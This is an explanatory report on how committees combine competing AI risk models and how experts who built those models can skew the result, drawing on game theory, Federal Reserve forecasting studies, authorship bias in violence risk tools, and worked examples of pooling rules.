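# How committees judge AI risk models, and how members who argue for their own work distort the result

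## What does a committee judging AI risk models have to decide?

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how likely an AI system is to contribute to serious harm, and how large the harm would be. Regulators and AI companies want such estimates because tests of what an AI system can do don't show how much damage would follow, or how often. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods, and finds no consensus on what they should be.

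Different groups have built different risk models, and a committee in a regulator, a company or a scientific body usually has to turn them into one verdict. Few people understand AI risk models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do have built one. In this report, a "builder" is a person who made one of the risk models under review, or whose organisation did.

### Structure and numbers

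*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year, which makes 1,000 attempts. An attack succeeds only if the group breaks into the network (probability 0.2), spreads through it without being caught (0.5) and locks data that the victim cannot restore (0.5). Multiplying the three gives 0.05, so 50 attacks succeed. At $2 million each, the yearly damage is $100 million. If the groups have an AI system, attempts rise to 1,500 and the chance of breaking in rises to 0.3, so the chance of success becomes 0.075 and the damage $225 million. The extra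 $125 million is the "uplift", the risk model's estimate of the harm that AI adds.

A committee member who argues that 0.3 should be 0.25 is disputing a number. The change lowers the total to $187.5 million and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Another member may dispute the model's structure, objecting that the groups also try a second route, through a supplier, which works 5% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.075)(1 − 0.05), or about 0.12, and the damage rises to roughly $364 million, even though the original numbers are the same.

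Multiplying the probabilities of steps also relies on a hidden structural assumption, that the steps are independent. Suppose experts think an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a probability of 0.9 for each of two steps, or weak, with a probability of 0.1 for each. They would put each step at 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.25. The correct probability is the average over the two cases, (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that AI capabilities tend to rise together, yet most current risk models assume independence. Removing the assumption takes a lot of work, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs whose correlation someone would have to estimate.

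### Two published approaches

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use much the same method as the ransomware example. They build each scenario from a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, which they narrow to a handful. For each scenario, they first estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage without AI, then ask experts how AI would change these estimates.

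The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to complete a given step of an attack, assuming that a particular benchmark task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, so that a new model's test score can later be converted into a level of risk. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discusses the answers with the others and revises. A computer simulation draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a claim of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual damage". The simulation picks experts at random with equal chances, so the choice to weight them equally is made before any committee meets. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*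 to build nine detailed risk models of cyberattacks.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to how AI companies define the thresholds beyond which they promise extra safeguards. Many of the definitions use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which leave room for argument over whether an AI model has crossed the threshold. The researchers propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a few possible states and each arrow marks an influence. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Builders choose the nodes and arrows in one step and fill in the tables in another, which keeps the structure visibly separate from the numbers.

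A toy version, again with invented figures, has two causes and one effect. An AI system writes convincing phishing emails with probability 0.5, and a company's email filter is strong with probability 0.6. An employee opens a malicious email with probability 0.3 if the emails are convincing and the filter is weak, 0.1 if only one of those conditions holds, and 0.02 if neither does. Averaging over the combinations, weighted by how likely each is, gives a probability of 0.116 that an employee opens a malicious email. If a test then shows that the AI system does write convincing emails, the first probability becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.18. In a full network, the last node would be the threshold itself, with states running from "low" to "intolerable". Jackson and colleagues have not built that full network. Their phishing diagram is an illustration and, like the toy version, ends with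 an employee opening an email.

The two approaches are more alike than their labels suggest, because Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to join their steps. But one estimates how much damage to expect from a particular kind of attack, while the other estimates the probability that the whole situation has crossed a threshold. The first result is in dollars and the second is a probability, so a committee cannot simply average them.

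### The missing test

In most fields, people can choose between rival risk models by waiting to see what happens. An insurer, for example, can check a flood model against flood records as they accumulate. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues explains that this fails for catastrophic AI risk because the events have not happened, the near misses are poorly documented, and the purpose of the modelling is to prevent the outcomes that would test the models.

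The absence of a catastrophe also does little to show which risk model is right. If one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 0.904 under the first and 0.990 under the second. A committee that began by considering the two equally likely should end the decade at only about 52 to 48 in favour of the lower figure.

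In cybersecurity, data on smaller and more frequent harms help a little in judging risk models. But damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the usual registers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether an attacker used AI. Murray and colleagues add that AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time, so it is hard to trace a change in the statistics to a particular level of capability.

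Builders of risk models have proposed partial substitutes. One is to vary each input and see whether the result changes a lot, which exposes fragile models but not stable ones that are wrong. Murray and colleagues also falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and showed the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts can catch gross mistakes, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and it could not detect errors that the expert and the builders share. Their most promising suggestion is to register predictions in advance for uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have an AI system's help with people who do not. Such a study can test one step of a risk model but not the whole chain of steps.

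### Several risk models, and several kinds of judge

The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, whom the paper does not name. Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who lead the Bayesian-network work, and Malcolm Murray, who leads the scenario-based work, drafted most of the paper. The main published comparison of the two approaches is therefore not an outside review. The people who wrote it helped build the approaches, though they are candid about the weaknesses of both.

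The emerging consensus at the workshop was that the field should expect several risk models rather than look for a single best one. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator enforcing a threshold may want a cautious upper bound, while a company choosing between safeguards needs to know only which one helps more. Second, when uncertainty is this great, a set of risk models built on different assumptions (an "ensemble") provides information that no single model can. Agreement among the models raises confidence, while disagreement shows the committee which assumption is driving the result. The models may also give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to act on.

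The argument is sound only if the risk models are independent of one another. Agreement between two models that share experts, benchmarks and a list of attack steps is weak evidence. The participants also thought that many current methods yield only lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover a fraction of what could go wrong. Averaging lower bounds does not produce a central estimate.

Workshop participants agreed less about who should do what. Some wanted the companies that provide AI models to produce at least the baseline risk models, with outside evaluators free to check, challenge or extend them. The workshop paper also holds that no organisation should sell services to an AI developer and later audit it. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar division, in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set beforehand,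 though they leave the final choice to policymakers. The workshop paper also warns that broad participation can make a process more legitimate but creates openings for "strategic pressure", while a small specialist body may struggle to win trust. These are considered opinions, as nobody at the workshop had tried the arrangements on AI risk models and measured the result.

### The committee's four tasks

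A committee faced with competing risk models has to choose which to admit, decide how much weight each deserves, combine them, and report the result. Suppose three models of the same scenario put the extra yearly damage from AI at $50 million, $125 million and $900 million.

The committee first decides which models to admit, and this decision can matter most. With all three included, the plain average is about $358 million. If the committee rejects the third, perhaps because its builders will not disclose their inputs, the average drops to $87.5 million. Weighting has a smaller effect, since keeping the third model at 20% of the weight, with 40% for each of the others, gives an average of $250 million. The committee must separately choose a pooling rule, the formula that turns several estimates into one. Using the median instead of the average gives $125 million, no matter how high the highest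 estimate is.

Finally, the committee has to decide how to report its result. It could defensibly write "$125 million" or "between $50 million and $900 million, depending on how fast defenders adapt", but a minister or a company board would probably act differently on the two. So a member who has lost the argument over weights can still regain much of that influence by shaping the report's wording. Some fields split the committee's work between a proponent who argues for a risk model, an evaluator who weighs all the models and an integrator who is responsible for the combined result, but on many committees the same people do all three jobs.

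### Advocacy and honest disagreement

Advocacy here means pushing the group towards one's own risk model or preferred conclusion further than the shared evidence warrants. It can be unintentional, because someone who has spent a year building a risk model may sincerely find its assumptions more natural than anyone else does.

Disagreement alone is not evidence of advocacy. SaferAI, the organisation where Murray's team works, compared an AI system's estimates with those of two groups of human experts and found that they were close to only one group's. The two human groups had disagreed on a question about cyber risk. Rivalry between builders isn't needed to explain that, since people bring different experience to a question with little data. A committee that treated every outlying estimate as advocacy would discard the information it convened to collect.

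Members who disagree honestly differ from advocates in what would change their minds. An honest member holds every risk model to the same standard of proof, including the one they built, and would accept an argument that moved the estimate in an unwelcome direction. An advocate does this less, or not at all. In fields where outcomes arrive regularly, a member's bias eventually shows in their record. AI risk models lack such regular outcomes, so the committee can't use a track record to tell whether a builder who says 0.3 when everyone else says 0.2 is exaggerating or knows more.

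A committee also cannot assume that pressure pushes risk estimates in only one direction. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that leading AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks as modest. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues warn that the security industry may overstate threats in its reports to drive demand, and those reports are a main source of data for these risk models.

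Keeping people who build risk models off the committee is difficult because few others are qualified to judge them. A useful judge needs to know both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and Murray and colleagues call that combination rare. They report that estimating a single risk model can take such experts up to a month of part-time work. Halstead and Righetti, who built their own risk model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), say that even in cybersecurity, few published models explain how AI capabilities might cause harm.

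The acknowledgements in these papers show that a small group of people build and review these models. Murray's team thanks Halstead and Righetti among its advisers and reviewers. Both Murray's team and the Bayesian-network team thank Richard Mallah and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who built a third method with two colleagues. Wisakanto also co-wrote the workshop paper, and Mallah reviewed its manuscript. None of this is improper, and a young field should want outside comment. A committee that excluded everyone who had built, advised on or reviewed a competing risk model would lose many of the people best able to find mistakes.

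## Why do experts argue for their own models?

A committee member who built a risk model may push it because they trust it too much, want a particular decision, want to look well informed, or have an income or employer that depends on it. All four reasons look the same to the rest of the committee, who see only a member who gives an estimate of 0.3 and won't change it. But a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, removing the reward for exaggeration won't affect a member who believes their own estimate, and excluding people with a financial interest won't exclude those who are protecting their reputation.

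### Trusting familiar work

A model builder who has spent months estimating that a criminal group has a 0.3 chance of breaking into a network remembers the evidence behind that number, the alternatives she tried and the objections she answered. She knows a rival's estimate of 0.2 only from a finished report, which gives the conclusion and a few of the reasons. Even when she compares the two in good faith, hers seems better supported because she knows much more about how it was made. The range she gives around her estimate is also likely to be too narrow, since she has fixed the faults she could think of and cannot allow for the ones she missed.

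An expert is unlikely to find her own bias by looking inward. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys of psychologists and psychiatrists who assess defendants for courts. The respondents named willpower and introspection as cures for bias, and saw more bias in their colleagues' judgements than in their own. If a committee asks its members who is biased, they will probably name mostly other members.

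### Wanting a particular decision

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes what happens when an adviser knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision. In their model, the adviser faces no direct penalty for what they say, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Their standard example is easy to apply to AI risk.

Suppose the extra yearly damage from an AI system could be anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and only the builder knows the true figure. The committee wants to act on the true figure, but the builder wants it to act on a figure $10 million higher. Both judge a miss by the square of its size, so a $20 million miss is four times as bad as a $10 million one.

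If the committee believed exact figures, a builder who knew the damage was $50 million would report $60 million. The committee can foresee this and subtract $10 million, but the builder can foresee that too and report $70 million. No exact figure stays credible, because the builder would always rather have the committee believe a slightly higher one.

The committee can still trust broad claims. Suppose the builder can say only "below $30 million" or "above $30 million", and the committee acts on the middle of whichever range it hears, $15 million or $65 million. A builder who knows that the damage is $20 million would like the committee to act on $30 million. The truthful answer falls $15 million short of that, while the false one overshoots by $35 million. The builder therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available is too large. The dividing line must be exactly $30 million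 because a builder who knows that the damage is $30 million wants the committee to act on $40 million, which is equally far from $15 million and $65 million.

The further apart the two sides are, the fewer messages are credible. A builder who wants the figure $1 million too high can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, while one who wants it $25 million too high can convey nothing. In the two-message case, the committee's typical (root-mean-square) error is about $18 million, compared with $29 million with no advice and zero with full honesty. The low range is much narrower than the high one, so a low estimate from someone who leans high carries more information than a high one.

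In this model the committee gets vaguer information but is not misled on average, because it knows the size and direction of the builder's bias. That assumption is doubtful for AI risk. Commercial interests push some estimates down and others up, and a committee that misjudges a member's bias adds its own error when it corrects for it. Real committees also give the builder a vote or include the builder's estimate in an average, so a builder who shades that vote or estimate can change the result directly, unless the rule for combining them removes the benefit of doing so.

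A builder can have the incentive that Crawford and Sobel describe without being selfish. For example, a builder who thinks regulators respond too weakly to risk may raise the estimate to get the safeguards the public needs.

### Wanting to look well informed

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) considers experts who don't care about the decision but want an audience to think they are skilled. The audience judges them by comparing what they said with what later happened.

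Such experts may have reason not to be honest. Suppose a committee starts out 90% sure that an AI system adds little to the damage from an attack, and an expert runs a private test that points to a large addition. Half of all experts are skilled, with tests that are right 90% of the time. The other half are unskilled, with tests that are right 50% of the time, and the expert doesn't know which half she belongs to. Tests are right 70% of the time on average, so hers raises the probability of a large addition from 10% to about 21%, and she should still think her result is probably wrong.

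Suppose the committee expects honest reports. If the expert gives one, there is a 79% chance that events will contradict it, and the committee will then lower its probability that she is skilled from 50% to 17%. If she instead claims that her test pointed to a small addition, there is the same 79% chance that the committee will raise that probability to 64%. So she goes along with the consensus, and the committee never hears the evidence that should have doubled its estimate. If the committee understands her incentive, it learns nothing from either report.

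Ottaviani and Sørensen also analysed a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. Forecasters in such a contest gain little by being right when many others are too, so their forecasts differ more than their information justifies. Concern for reputation can therefore pull an estimate towards the consensus or away from it, depending on what the audience rewards.

People usually have to judge AI risk forecasters without seeing any outcome. *Reputation and Forecast Revisions* (Tillmann, 2011) describes Ehrbeck and Waldmann's model of forecasters in that position. Some make very small revisions to look like established and accurate forecasters, who rarely need large ones. Others revise boldly to suggest that they have superior new information. Someone who has built and published a risk model has a further reason not to revise. If she lowers her estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 during a meeting,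 her colleagues may take the change as an admission that the published number was wrong, and no event is likely to prove her right soon.

### Money and loyalty

People who design tools for predicting violence can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert witness fees. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) lists these among the reasons a designer might want a tool to perform well, along with research funding and career advancement. An organisation that builds AI risk models could gain in similar ways if a regulator adopted its method. A committee member who responds to such a reward acts much like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model.

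Loyalty can bias experts without their intending it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how an expert witness hired by the prosecution or the defence may begin to feel part of a team, give more attention to evidence that fits the team's position and disregard evidence that doesn't. Researchers call this "adversarial allegiance".

It is hard to show that being hired by one side biases an expert, because lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them* points out that most of the evidence comes from patterns in real cases, which cannot show why experts lean towards the side that retained them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues addressed this problem with an experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists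 and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

The experiment is good evidence that allegiance can shift a professional's score even when the instrument has a manual and a scoring sheet. AI risk models leave more to judgement than that. But people who work for AI companies or campaigning organisations have usually chosen their employer as well as been chosen by it. On a real committee, a member's views may therefore have led them to their employer rather than come from working there, a problem that Murrie's team removed in the laboratory.

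### Forecasts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, allows a test outside the laboratory. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks all submit economic forecasts, but only some of the presidents vote on the committee at any one time. A president without a vote who wants a different interest rate has to persuade the others, and a forecast is one way to do it.

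Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, compared the inflation forecasts of voters and non-voters. Non-voters who favoured tighter policy, meaning higher interest rates to restrain inflation, systematically forecast higher inflation than the consensus, while those who favoured looser policy forecast lower inflation. Tillmann concluded that non-voters were using their forecasts to influence policy.

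A link between members' forecasts and their policy views could be innocent, because someone who sincerely expects high inflation will forecast it and also want higher interest rates. Tillmann's evidence is stronger because it rests on a difference between voters and non-voters. Presidents take turns to vote, and losing a vote for a year shouldn't change what a person believes about inflation.

Comparing voters with non-voters still doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because governors always vote. Every non-voter is therefore a regional president, and presidents may differ from governors in other ways. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, found such a difference even among people who voted. Presidents who wanted higher rates than the majority forecast higher inflation, but governors who dissented in the same direction did not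 reliably do so. Following the same president through years with and without a vote would be a better test.

Schultefrankenfeld studied members from 1992 to 2005 who had voted at least once in the preceding half-year. For each member, he calculated the average gap between the interest rate the member wanted and the rate the committee set, then compared it with the gap between the member's forecast and the most common forecast. He had forecasts from 191 member-meetings in February and 139 in July. A member who had wanted rates a quarter of a percentage point higher tended to forecast inflation about 0.25 to 0.34 points above the most common forecast, depending on the forecast horizon. At the longest horizon, five quarters, the link becomes too weak to be reliable if members' forecasts are compared with the average forecast instead.

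The same dissenters forecast lower unemployment. Anyone who thought the economy was running too hot would predict that, and so would an advocate trying to make a plausible case for higher rates.

Schultefrankenfeld looked for exaggeration in 124 cases where the same member forecast the same year's inflation in February and again in July. Members who came to favour higher rates generally raised their inflation forecasts, but the 25 who moved between the majority and the dissenting minority hardly changed theirs. He took this as evidence against exaggeration, since people who had just broken with the majority would have had the most reason to exaggerate.

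That evidence for sincerity is weaker than it first appears. It comes from only twenty-five cases, six of which were dissenters returning to the majority. Schultefrankenfeld himself suggests that members who had already drawn attention by switching may have kept their forecasts moderate to avoid drawing more, which would also be strategic. His result is consistent with Tillmann's if members shade their forecasts mainly when they have no other way to object. A non-voter has only arguments and forecasts, while a member who has just dissented has already objected by voting. Neither author tested this explanation directly.

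The instructions complicate both studies because each member was supposed to forecast what would happen under the monetary policy that the member considered appropriate. Someone who wants high rates and assumes that the committee will adopt them should, other things being equal, forecast *lower* inflation. Schultefrankenfeld interprets the dissenters' forecasts as predictions of what would happen without the tightening they wanted. AI risk estimates can diverge in the same way. If one builder assumes that a company will add safeguards and another assumes that it won't, they can submit very different damage figures even though they agree about every fact. A chair who hasn't asked about these assumptions could mistake the difference for advocacy.

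There is good evidence that members' beliefs really differ. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) calculated the inflation each member would expect if they learned mainly from the inflation they had lived through. In votes from March 1951 to January 2014, members whose experience-based forecast was one standard deviation higher than that of others at the same meeting were about a third more likely than usual to dissent in favour of tighter policy, and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of looser policy. Members gave their experience a weight of roughly 37% in their own inflation forecasts.

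These members all had access to the same staff forecasts and historical data. They did not choose the inflation they had lived through, so the pattern is hard to explain as strategy. Malmendier and colleagues allow that living through high inflation might make a person more averse to it, and that this aversion could affect the forecast, but they find a difference in belief more convincing. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a project that reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers coded thousands of the reasons that members gave for their positions and traced most disagreement to different views of how the economy works, rather than to different goals. Stated reasons are weaker evidence than life histories, however, because a strategic member would also give respectable economic reasons.

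Sincere beliefs can still damage a forecast. Malmendier and colleagues cite Christina and David Romer's earlier finding that the committee's departures from the staff forecast made its predictions less accurate. If familiarity can do this on a subject with decades of monthly data, it can probably distort estimates of the chance that a criminal group will use a new AI system successfully even more.

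The same forecasts show some signs that members cared about their reputations. Tillmann tested whether members' forecast errors were related to how much they had just revised their forecasts, using revisions between 1992 and 2000. Members tended to overreact to new information in February, while several groups underreacted in July, when the outcome was closer. For inflation, both tendencies were especially strong among non-voters. The July pattern grew stronger after 1994, when the Federal Reserve became more open about its decisions. These results match the theory, but members who sincerely overestimated the value of early data would also overreact in February, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Individual forecasts also stayed secret for about ten years, so members' audience was mainly one another, whereas builders of AI risk models publish under their own names.

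### Authors who test their own tools

The central bank studies concern opinions about the economy. Singh and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a builder judging a risk model. They examined whether tools for predicting violence perform better when their designers run the test. Clinicians and courts use such tools to rate how likely a prisoner or psychiatric patient is to offend again.

The researchers obtained usable data from 83 studies of the nine most widely used tools, covering 104 groups and 30,165 people. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags a person who later offends by the odds that it flags one who doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the tool is no better than chance. Studies with a designer among the authors had an average ratio of 6.22, compared with 3.08 for independent studies. If a tool wrongly flagged half the people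 who didn't offend, it would catch about 75% of those who did at a ratio of 3.08, and about 86% at a ratio of 6.22.

The gap is large but uncertain. Designers helped study only 12 of the 104 groups. The main analysis counted people rated moderate or high risk as flagged, but Singh and colleagues found no clear difference when they counted only those rated high risk. The result also became borderline after they adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, and it was not statistically significant when they counted a tool's translators as designers.

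Even if designers' studies reliably report better results for a tool than other studies do, that would not prove bias. Designers may train their assessors better, follow the manual more closely, and test the tool on the kind of people they made it for. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no sign that assessors' training or the agreement between them explained the gap. But training was reported for only 37 of the 104 groups, and the researchers say they lacked the detail to test the explanation properly, so more faithful use of the tools could still be the reason.

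Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether designers' studies of their own tools report better results than independent studies. Blair and colleagues found an average correlation between score and outcome of 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped to design two of the three tools in that review, re-examined the evidence on those two and found that designers and outsiders got similar results. They may have been right, since they included unpublished studies and removed overlapping samples. Singh and colleagues object that the re-examination offered no statistical test. Readers who cannot judge the methods have little to go on except who wrote each review.

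The innocent explanation is only partly reassuring for a committee, because a tool that works well only when its designers use it will disappoint everyone else who adopts it. With AI risk models, a second team could run the same elicitation (the planned procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts) with different experts and see whether it gets similar figures. That would reveal whether the results depend on the builders, but not whose figures were right. Independent researchers could at least investigate that question for the violence tools, because they had records of who went on to offend.

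### Reviewers who compete with the people they review

A committee member who has built a model also judges rivals' work. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested how competition affects such judgements. One of the researchers writes in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that 144 people played a simplified version of scientific publishing in a laboratory. They made pictures and reviewed one another's work to decide which pictures would be exhibited.

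Competition encouraged more varied and innovative pictures, but also more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that players marked down rivals to improve their own chances, and that rejections rose but the accepted art did not get better. A committee may find it harder to notice when a member marks down good rival work than when they praise their own.

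The innocent explanation here is that reviewers had different tastes. The researchers controlled the incentives, so people with unusual tastes had not sorted themselves into competitive situations, as they may in a real profession. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for a causal effect of competition than the Federal Reserve or violence-tool studies are for a causal effect of self-interest. It doesn't fully isolate the motive, because competition also made the pictures more varied, and reviewers may honestly disagree more about varied pictures. Balietti and colleagues still had a direct reason to suspect that the unfair reviews were strategic.

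How much of this applies to AI risk depends on whether a committee plans to adopt one model or several. If it will adopt only one, each builder gains from a rival's rejection, as the players did. If it will keep several, each builder gains less. Committee members also have to give reasons to colleagues they will meet again, which may restrain them, but they have more at stake than players in a game, which may have the opposite effect.

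### What is known about AI risk experts

Very little of this research covers people who estimate AI risk. The closest evidence is about what experts know and which broad view they hold. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The experts who worried least about catastrophe were the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

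The link between people's risk estimates and something close to their research field is ambiguous, as is a link between an inflation forecast and an interest-rate vote. Learning the arguments about AI risk may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may learn the arguments or take jobs in which everyone knows them. Specialists may also absorb their colleagues' opinions along with the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations, and none of them involves people deliberately skewing their estimates.

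The evidence on employers is even thinner. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that working for an AI developer lowers a person's risk estimate, or that working for a safety organisation raises it, after accounting for the opinions people held before they took the job. There also seems to be no equivalent of the study by Singh and colleagues for AI risk models, comparing builders' assessments of their own models with those of equally qualified outsiders.

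Some of the missing studies would be fairly cheap. Organisers could ask experts to estimate the same step of an attack and tell a random half that a regulator will use the answers to set a threshold. Because the split is random, any difference between the two halves' estimates would come from knowing about the threshold. Organisers could also ask both builders and outsiders to register predictions for uplift studies. If builders' predictions systematically erred further than outsiders' towards the builders' own published figures, that would be evidence of bias, but a design like the first would be needed to show whether the builders believed their predictions.

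## How far can one advocate move the group's figure?

A committee's pooling rule limits how far one member can move the result by exaggerating. Suppose five members estimate the probability that criminals will use an AI system in a major cyberattack next year, and answer 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16%. Four common rules combine these estimates into one figure. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the n estimates in ascending order.

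- The mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. Here it is 30/5, or 6%.
- The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even. Here it is 4%.
- The trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest estimates and averages the rest: (pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₖ)/(n − 2k). Leaving out one at each end gives (3 + 4 + 5)/3, or 4%.
- The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds and takes the nth root, O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and converts the result back to a probability, O/(1 + O). Here O is about 0.048 and the result is about 4.6%.

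The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so someone who moves from 0.1% to 0.2% changes it about as much as someone who moves from 1% to 2%. The arithmetic mean barely changes when someone moves from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The table shows what happens if the fifth member changes their answer and the other four keep theirs.

| Pooling rule | Fifth member says 16% | Says 80% | Says 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
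| Mean | 6% | 18.8% | 2.8% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 8.2% | 1.1% |

If the committee takes the mean, the fifth member can triple the result by exaggerating upwards but can only about halve it by exaggerating downwards, because the honest estimates are already close to zero. The geometric mean of odds lets a member who wants a low figure pull the result down much further. Under this rule, a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% becomes the group's figure, so a committee that uses it has to forbid both answers.

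Suppose the committee will require a safeguard if its figure exceeds 5%. Under the mean, the fifth member can trigger the requirement with any estimate above 11%. Under the geometric mean of odds, they would need to give an estimate of about 23%, and under the median or the trimmed mean, no estimate would be high enough.

The median and the trimmed mean look equally robust against one advocate, but the median holds up better against two. If the member who said 5% also says 80%, the median is still 4%, but the trimmed mean jumps to 29% because it leaves out only one of the two high answers. Three of the five members acting together can set the median wherever they like.

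### When the outlier is right

The median protects the committee from a member who exaggerates because it ignores how far the highest estimate is from the others. It stays at 4% whether the fifth member says 5% or 80%, so the committee also loses the warning if that member has found a real weakness that the others missed.

Suppose the attack would cost $1 billion and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard is then worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 5%. If the true probability is 16%, the expected loss is $160 million. A committee that relies on the median will turn the safeguard down, while one that relies on the mean will buy it.

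If the committee thinks each member is equally likely to have the right risk model, it should put the probability of an attack at the mean of their estimates, even when one of them is 80%. But an advocate benefits from that assumption, because it gives their estimate a fifth of the weight however poor the reasons for it are. The mean is also inaccurate when the outlier is right, giving 6% when the truth is 16%. The five estimates are the same whether the fifth member is exaggerating or well informed, so the committee can only find out which by examining the reasons behind them.

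### How seats become weights

Some committees ask members to divide weight among the risk models instead of estimating the probability themselves. Suppose a committee has five members, of whom three built model A, one built model B and one built model C. Each member gives 80% of the weight to their own model and 10% to each of the others, perhaps sincerely. The average weight for A is then (80 + 80 + 80 + 10 + 10)/5, or 52%, and B and C get 24% each.

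In this example, a model's weight is 10% plus 70% of its builders' share of the committee seats, regardless of the model's quality. The three damage estimates used earlier were $50 million, $125 million and $900 million a year. If model A's estimate is the lowest, the weighted average is $272 million, and if it is the highest, the average is $510 million. Whoever appoints the committee can therefore nearly double its figure without any change in the estimates.

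Using the median makes this worse. The five weights for A are 80%, 80%, 80%, 10% and 10%, so the median is 80%, which leaves B and C with 10% each. The median limits the effect of a single outlier, but when a majority of members give the same weight, the median equals that weight.

Appointing an equal number of builders for each model removes any one model's advantage, but it also removes the information in the builders' judgments. With one builder for each of three models, every model gets a third of the weight, and it would still get a third if the builders gave their own models 100%. If a fourth member who built none of the models assigns weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the averages become 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. The differences between the models then come only from the fourth member's opinion, and they are a quarter as large as in that member's own weights.

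### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

A few extreme inputs dominated the average in a real assessment of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants. In 1982 the United States Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, to assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes the two studies that followed. The commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The commission also recommended that the industry do an independent study, partly to provide a "coordinated utility position", and a group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to cover 56 of the sites.

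Livermore asked eleven seismicity experts where earthquakes start and how often, and five ground-motion experts how shaking weakens with distance. It then ran simulations for every pairing of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert. EPRI used six teams of geoscientists for seismicity and three models for ground motion.

The two studies ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order. But a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, noted that their mean estimates of the yearly chance of damaging shaking differed greatly, with Livermore's consistently higher. This was partly because the largest estimates dominate the mean when estimates span several factors of ten.

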